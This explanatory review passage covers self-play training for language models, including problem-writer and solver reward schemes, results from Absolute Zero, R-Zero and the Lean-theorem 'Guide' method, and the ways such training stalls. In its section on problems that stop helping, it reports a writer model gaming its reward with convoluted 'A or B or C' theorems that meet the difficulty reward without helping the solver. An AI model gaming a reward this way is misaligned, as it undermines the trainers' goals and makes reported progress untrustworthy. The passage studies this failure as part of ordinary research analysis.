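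There is little direct evidence on how varied the models' play stays as they train. In Adversarial Taboo, both sides began winning in fewer turns and with shorter messages. They may have become more efficient or settled on a few tricks. SPIRAL's model plays only its current self, without the archive of old versions that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used, so it has no particular protection against forgetting.

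All these experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model's starting score did not reliably predict how much it would gain. With SPIRAL, the model that could already reason at length improved by only 1.4 points, and Llama, which started with the lowest average, by 2.0.

### Sutskever's view in 2025

In November 2025, Sutskever discussed self-play with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel asked why no public proposals showed that it worked with language models. SPIRAL had been public for five months, but neither mentioned it.

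Sutskever said self-play had interested him because it could produce models from computing power alone, without data. But he now considered the form researchers had used so far, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow". He said it was good only for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategising.

He has given up his 2017 claim that the resulting ability is general. He may still believe that rivals keep producing new challenges and that greater ability keeps helping in a contest, since he didn't say otherwise.

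He gave no experimental evidence for the narrower view, and the results with language models only partly support it. Negotiation is one of the skills he named, and poker could count as strategising, but models trained on these games also did better at mathematics. However, much of that gain seems to come from abilities the models already had, and other training produced similar gains. He may also have had older systems in mind, which started with no knowledge of language and so had much less to transfer.

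Sutskever thinks self-play has "found a home" in related methods such as debate, in which models argue against each other, and prover-verifier training, in which one model produces an answer and another checks it. He also mentioned AI judges that earn rewards for finding mistakes in another model's work. In these methods, models compete on the work researchers want done, so the training depends less on skills transferring from a game. Methods in which models write their own problems also depend less on this transfer.

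He also said that competition can encourage variety, because agents that work on the same problem and can see one another's approaches each have a reason to try something else. Earlier in the interview he had told Patel that "competition loves specialization", in markets as in evolution, and he expected AI companies to settle into separate niches even if their systems could learn anything. On this view, competition makes agents more different from one another, rather than making them all more generally intelligent. The players in SPIRAL have no such reason to differ, since the same network plays both sides.

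## Language models that set problems for themselves

Learning to win at poker improves a model's mathematics only if the skill transfers. A more direct method is to have the model write mathematics or programming problems in one role and solve them in another. Researchers call this asymmetric self-play because the two roles have different tasks. It is a good test of Sutskever's claim because mathematics, unlike noughts and crosses, always has harder problems to solve.

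### Where the two roles conflict

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. If the writer's reward were the negative of the solver's, the writer would do best by setting impossible problems. Designers therefore give the writer no reward for problems the solver always or never solves.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the solver attempt each problem several times. If *r* is the share of attempts that succeed, the writer earns

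1 − r

when *r* is between 0 and 1, and nothing when it is exactly 0 or 1. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a different rule:

1 − 2|r − ½|.

| Solve rate | Writer's reward in Absolute Zero | Writer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, if the solver can sometimes succeed, it averages *r* and the writer earns 1 − *r*, ignoring extra penalties for wrong or badly formatted answers. One role's gain is therefore the other's loss. Their only shared interest is in avoiding impossible problems, which earn both of them nothing. Under R-Zero's rule, both roles also benefit when the solver gets better at hard problems. If the solve rate rises from 20% to 40%, the writer's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The writer's reward starts to fall only when the solve rate rises above 50%.

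Both rules push the writer to set harder problems as the solver improves. If the solver practises a type of problem until its success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the writer's reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1 under the first rule and from 1 to 0.2 under the second. The solver needs harder problems too, because it learns by comparing its good attempts with its bad ones. The variance of its results is *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, where all its attempts have the same result.

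The solver's reward is therefore a poor measure of progress. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver trained for ten steps between updates to the writer. Its accuracy dropped sharply whenever it received a new set of harder questions, though it hadn't become worse at mathematics.

### Problems checked by running a program

Absolute Zero uses programming problems because a computer can check them. Each consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose the program squares a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 10. The solver may have to predict the 10, or find an input that produces 10, in which case −3 would also be correct. In the third type of problem, the solver is given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and must write a program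 that also works on pairs it wasn't given.

The same network writes and solves the problems. Given some of its earlier problems, it has to write a different one. The system then runs the proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged.

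They then tested the models on mathematics and on programming tasks written by people. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming before | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 18.8% | 26.5% | 51.2% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 23.9% | 39.1% | 56.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 20.2% | 43.0% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 6.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

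The 7-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only programming. Two models that started from the same network and trained on 22,000 programming problems chosen by people gained 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. Their results support this for mathematics but not for programming, where the 14-billion-parameter model gained slightly less than the smallest. That model also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter model, which is odd for a larger model of the same family. As with the models trained on poker, part of the gain may come from learning to use and present knowledge the model already had.

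An adapting opponent contributed surprisingly little. In a test with the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the score from 39.8% to 46.8%. Training only the solving role raised it to 45.4%, so rewarding the problem-writing role for problems of the right difficulty added only 1.4 points. Even without that reward, the problem-writing role wasn't completely fixed, because the same network played both roles and so changed as the solver learned.

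### Answers decided by vote

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model and trains them separately, one to write questions and the other to solve them. In each round, the writer produces 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero has no program to check the answers, so it treats the most common one as correct, even if it is wrong. The solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree, which removes those that are too easy and many that are unclear.

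In R-Zero's reward, *r* is therefore the share of answers that agree with the majority, so the writer can earn the full reward for a question that is ambiguous rather than hard. If a question has two possible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the writer earns 1 and the question passes the filter. Training can also reinforce mistakes. If six answers out of ten contain the same error, training makes that error more common, and it will win the next vote by a larger margin.

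The model that writes the questions loses reward for repeating itself. The penalty for each question equals the share of the batch that is worded similarly, so a question that would earn 1 earns 0.9 if a tenth of the batch resembles it.

The *R-Zero* project page gives average mathematics scores after each round. For comparison, the third column shows scores for a solver trained on questions from an untrained writer.

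| Model | Before training | With an untrained writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 44.4% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2% | 51.9% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 54.7% |

Training the writer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero, but most of the improvement came in the first round. The models also did better on tests outside mathematics, though the size of that gain depends on how the researchers tested the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, the test of many academic subjects, the smaller model rose from 37.4% to 51.5% according to the project page, but from 50.6% to 55.5% according to the conference paper. The gain in the paper is about 5 points rather than 14, mainly because the starting score is much higher.

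A fourth round lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 49.1% to 46.5%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after the first round. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models start to decline later, but still decline. The evidence for the delay is limited, because they tested three sizes and the middle one did equally well after the first and second rounds. All three models stayed above their starting scores.

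### Problems that stop helping

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why models stop improving through this kind of self-play even with plenty of computing power. They trained their models for much longer than earlier studies had, on theorems written in the language Lean. Lean lets a computer check every step of a proof, so the models couldn't earn a reward by agreeing on a wrong answer. The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics.

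The solver had eight attempts at each theorem per round. For each theorem it hadn't yet proved, a separate writer proposed an easier, related one for practice. The writer's reward depended on the solve rate, much as in Absolute Zero, except that the writer also got no reward for the easiest 30% of problems in each batch.

With this reward alone, the writer eventually earned it without helping the solver. More than 80% of its theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. An "A or B or C" conclusion is true if any one of its parts is true, so the theorem can be provable and still confusing enough that the solver often fails. The solver had more solvable problems to practise on than before, but they helped it less in proving the original theorems.

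The writer kept producing new problems of suitable difficulty, but they taught the solver little of use. This failure differs from disengagement, in which neither side has anything to learn from, and from cycling, in which old strategies return.

### A third role to judge the problems

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the Guide, played by another copy of the same model. It gives each practice theorem up to 5 points for relevance to the unproved one. It also rates the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4 and notes whether any assumptions are unnecessary. The score is

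relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Negative totals count as zero, and so does any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4. The writer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty.

Suppose the Guide gives a practice theorem 4 for relevance and 1 for complexity, with no redundancy. Its score is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the writer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. The writer gets no reward for a tangled theorem with a complexity of 3, even if the solver proves it in only one of eight attempts, the solve rate that received the highest reward under the old system.

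People supplied much of the judgement behind this system. During a long trial run, the researchers read the theorems the writer produced, looked for flaws and told the Guide to give flawed theorems lower scores. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to use the right format. The Guide didn't learn during self-play, and they expect that harder theorems will require one that does. *J-Zero* (2026) already includes a judge that develops along with the writer and the solver.

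With the Guide, the writer's theorems stayed about as long and as simply worded as the originals. But giving the writer an unproved theorem to aim at seems to have mattered more than having the Guide judge its work. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the theorems it would eventually prove, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences of less than 1.1 points. When the writer had neither the Guide nor a target theorem, the method did no better than ordinary training on the original theorems.

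They also tried a writer that never changed. It did better than ordinary training but worse than a writer that learned, even one without a Guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem it produced. Learning to match the solver's level had added little in Absolute Zero, but there the writer shared a network with the solver, so it kept changing even without that training. Here the two were separate. A writer that adapts may also matter more in a longer run, once the solver has used up the easy material.

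### A small model against a much larger one

After 200 rounds of training on a set of theorems, a solver with 7 billion parameters had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The comparison favoured the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and was credited with any it had ever proved. The larger model had four attempts at each, without this training. The result shows that a small model can make up for its size with a great deal of training on a known set of problems, but not that it became better at mathematics than the larger model. Because Bailey and colleagues measured success on the theorems used in training, the result also doesn't show transfer to other mathematics.

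The comparison with ordinary training is more informative, because both started from the same small model. Self-play with the Guide passed the estimated long-run limit of ordinary training in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved, though it made 8 million attempts in total and ordinary training made 4 million. A second run of ordinary training might also have proved a few of these theorems, since they were chosen because one run failed to prove them.

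The improved curve still flattens. The formula they fitted is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where *R* is the share of theorems proved after *C* attempts and *R₀* is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the number of attempts at which the solver is halfway there, and *B* controls how fast it approaches. If *B* is 1, the solver has covered half the distance to the ceiling after *M* attempts, two thirds after 2*M*, four fifths after 4*M* and eight ninths after 8*M*, so each doubling brings less than the last.

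This formula always has a ceiling, so fitting it can't prove that one exists. Any curve for a fixed set of theorems must also level off at 100% or below. But the estimated ceiling is 67.1%, which would leave about a third of the theorems unproved however long training continued. The estimate was slightly lower when the researchers left out the last 30% of the run, so the true limit may be somewhat higher. Some theorems may be unprovable because of errors in translating them into Lean, though the researchers tried to remove these.

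### Falling entropy

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, focus on the solver instead of the writer. They trained models with Absolute Zero's method and measured their entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy is 0.69 when two continuations are equally likely and 0.06 when their probabilities are 99% and 1%. It fell during training, so the models explored less and less.

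Such a model can become more reliable at what it could already do while losing its rarer successes. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, its average score rises from 25.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, its average score falls from about 82% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

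Chae and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern. Self-play helped when models had few attempts at each problem, but with many attempts the original models did slightly better. The latter difference wasn't statistically significant, so the results don't show that the models lost abilities or gained new ones.

Chae and colleagues also argue that such training can't lead a model to a solution it had no chance of producing at the start, because it only makes existing answers more or less likely. Since language models give almost any text some tiny probability, Chae and colleagues add that each training step can raise the probability of very unlikely answers only by a limited factor. But these factors multiply, so nineteen doublings would turn a chance of one in a million into more than one in two. A more practical obstacle is that a model earns no reward for a solution it never happens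 to produce. Easier practice problems are meant to overcome this, and Bailey and colleagues' method did prove more theorems than repeated sampling from the starting model.

Bailey and colleagues also found that the writer can stop learning when the solver's entropy is low. With one common training method, the solver's entropy collapsed, and it came to solve each problem either always or never, which left the writer with no reward. They avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, which kept entropy stable. Even with this method, the writer drifted toward convoluted theorems when it had no Guide, so there seem to be at least two separate ways for the training to fail.

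### Running out of new information

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* that self-play stalls when a new round of problems and answers contains nothing that the previous round didn't. To measure this, they train a small language model on the text from one round and test how well it predicts the text from the next. The "learnable information gain" is the increase in the model's average error per word fragment from the old text to the new, so errors of 2.0 and 2.3 give a gain of 0.3.

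With a perfect predictor, the gain equals the difference between the two rounds' distributions (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) plus the change in entropy. Suppose the first round contains equal numbers of two questions and the second contains only one of them. The divergence is 0.69, but entropy falls by 0.69, so dropping a question produces no gain.

They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. The gain reached zero in the third round, and accuracy peaked in the fourth and clearly declined from the ninth. Entropy, the variance of rewards and two measures of variety in wording fluctuated without predicting the decline. Wang and colleagues report similar patterns in five other methods. This counts against entropy as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a lack of new information caused the decline, because another fault could have caused both.

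Unlike Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, the measure doesn't test for learnability, so it would rate random text as highly informative. Bailey and colleagues' convoluted theorems might also have scored well as they grew longer and stranger.

### Rewards that nothing outside checks

The remaining explanation is that the reward depends too little on whether answers are correct. R-Zero's voting is the clearest example, because the solver's own votes decide which answers count as correct, so training can make it more confident in its mistakes. The study of collapse in self-play cited in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also supports this explanation, as does a test in which Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's filter. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on tests outside mathematics fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, barely above the untrained model's 26.3%. But the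 filter removes easy questions as well as doubtful ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answers.

If wrong answers are the main problem, a reliable checker should prevent the decline. Bailey and colleagues used Lean to check proofs, and their solver kept getting better at the original theorems, with no sign of forgetting how to prove them. But the checker didn't stop the writer from producing useless theorems. Poor checking may therefore explain why R-Zero's models got worse, since wrong answers teach the solver something false. Training with correct answers slows down because useless theorems mostly waste the solver's time.

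The other explanations also make different predictions. If the cause is low entropy, keeping entropy high should prolong progress even when the problems are poor. If the cause is a lack of new information, progress should stop when the problems start to repeat. If the writer is exploiting its reward, progress can slow while entropy is stable and the problems are still new. Measuring information gain in a run like Bailey and colleagues' without the Guide would help distinguish the last two explanations.

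### Rewards for variety

OpenSIR, another system from 2025, is a partial counterexample to the claim that such systems reward only difficulty. Here too, one model writes and solves mathematics problems, but the writer is also rewarded for exploring different concepts. In the reported experiments, the system started from a single trivial problem and moved on to more advanced mathematics without outside supervision. This is evidence that rewarding variety can keep a writer from settling on one kind of problem, but it doesn't show that progress would continue through hundreds of rounds, which is the point at issue with Bailey and colleagues.

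R-Zero's results also suggest that variety helps. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 45.8% without the penalty for repetition. But the penalty compares only wording, so it can miss questions that look different and need the same calculation, such as one about the price of five pens and one about the distance a car travels in five minutes.

Later methods are designed to detect this kind of repetition. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes two that change R-Zero's reward. R-Diverse penalises questions that need similar solutions, both within a batch and across rounds. OCNR trains a detector to distinguish questions the solver has trained on from those it hasn't, and rewards the writer for questions that look new.

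These rewards still don't measure whether a new problem is useful. Bailey and colleagues' method comes closer because each practice theorem has to help with a particular theorem the solver hasn't proved. But those targets came from a collection of problems that people had written, so the problem writer didn't have to decide which mathematics was worth learning.
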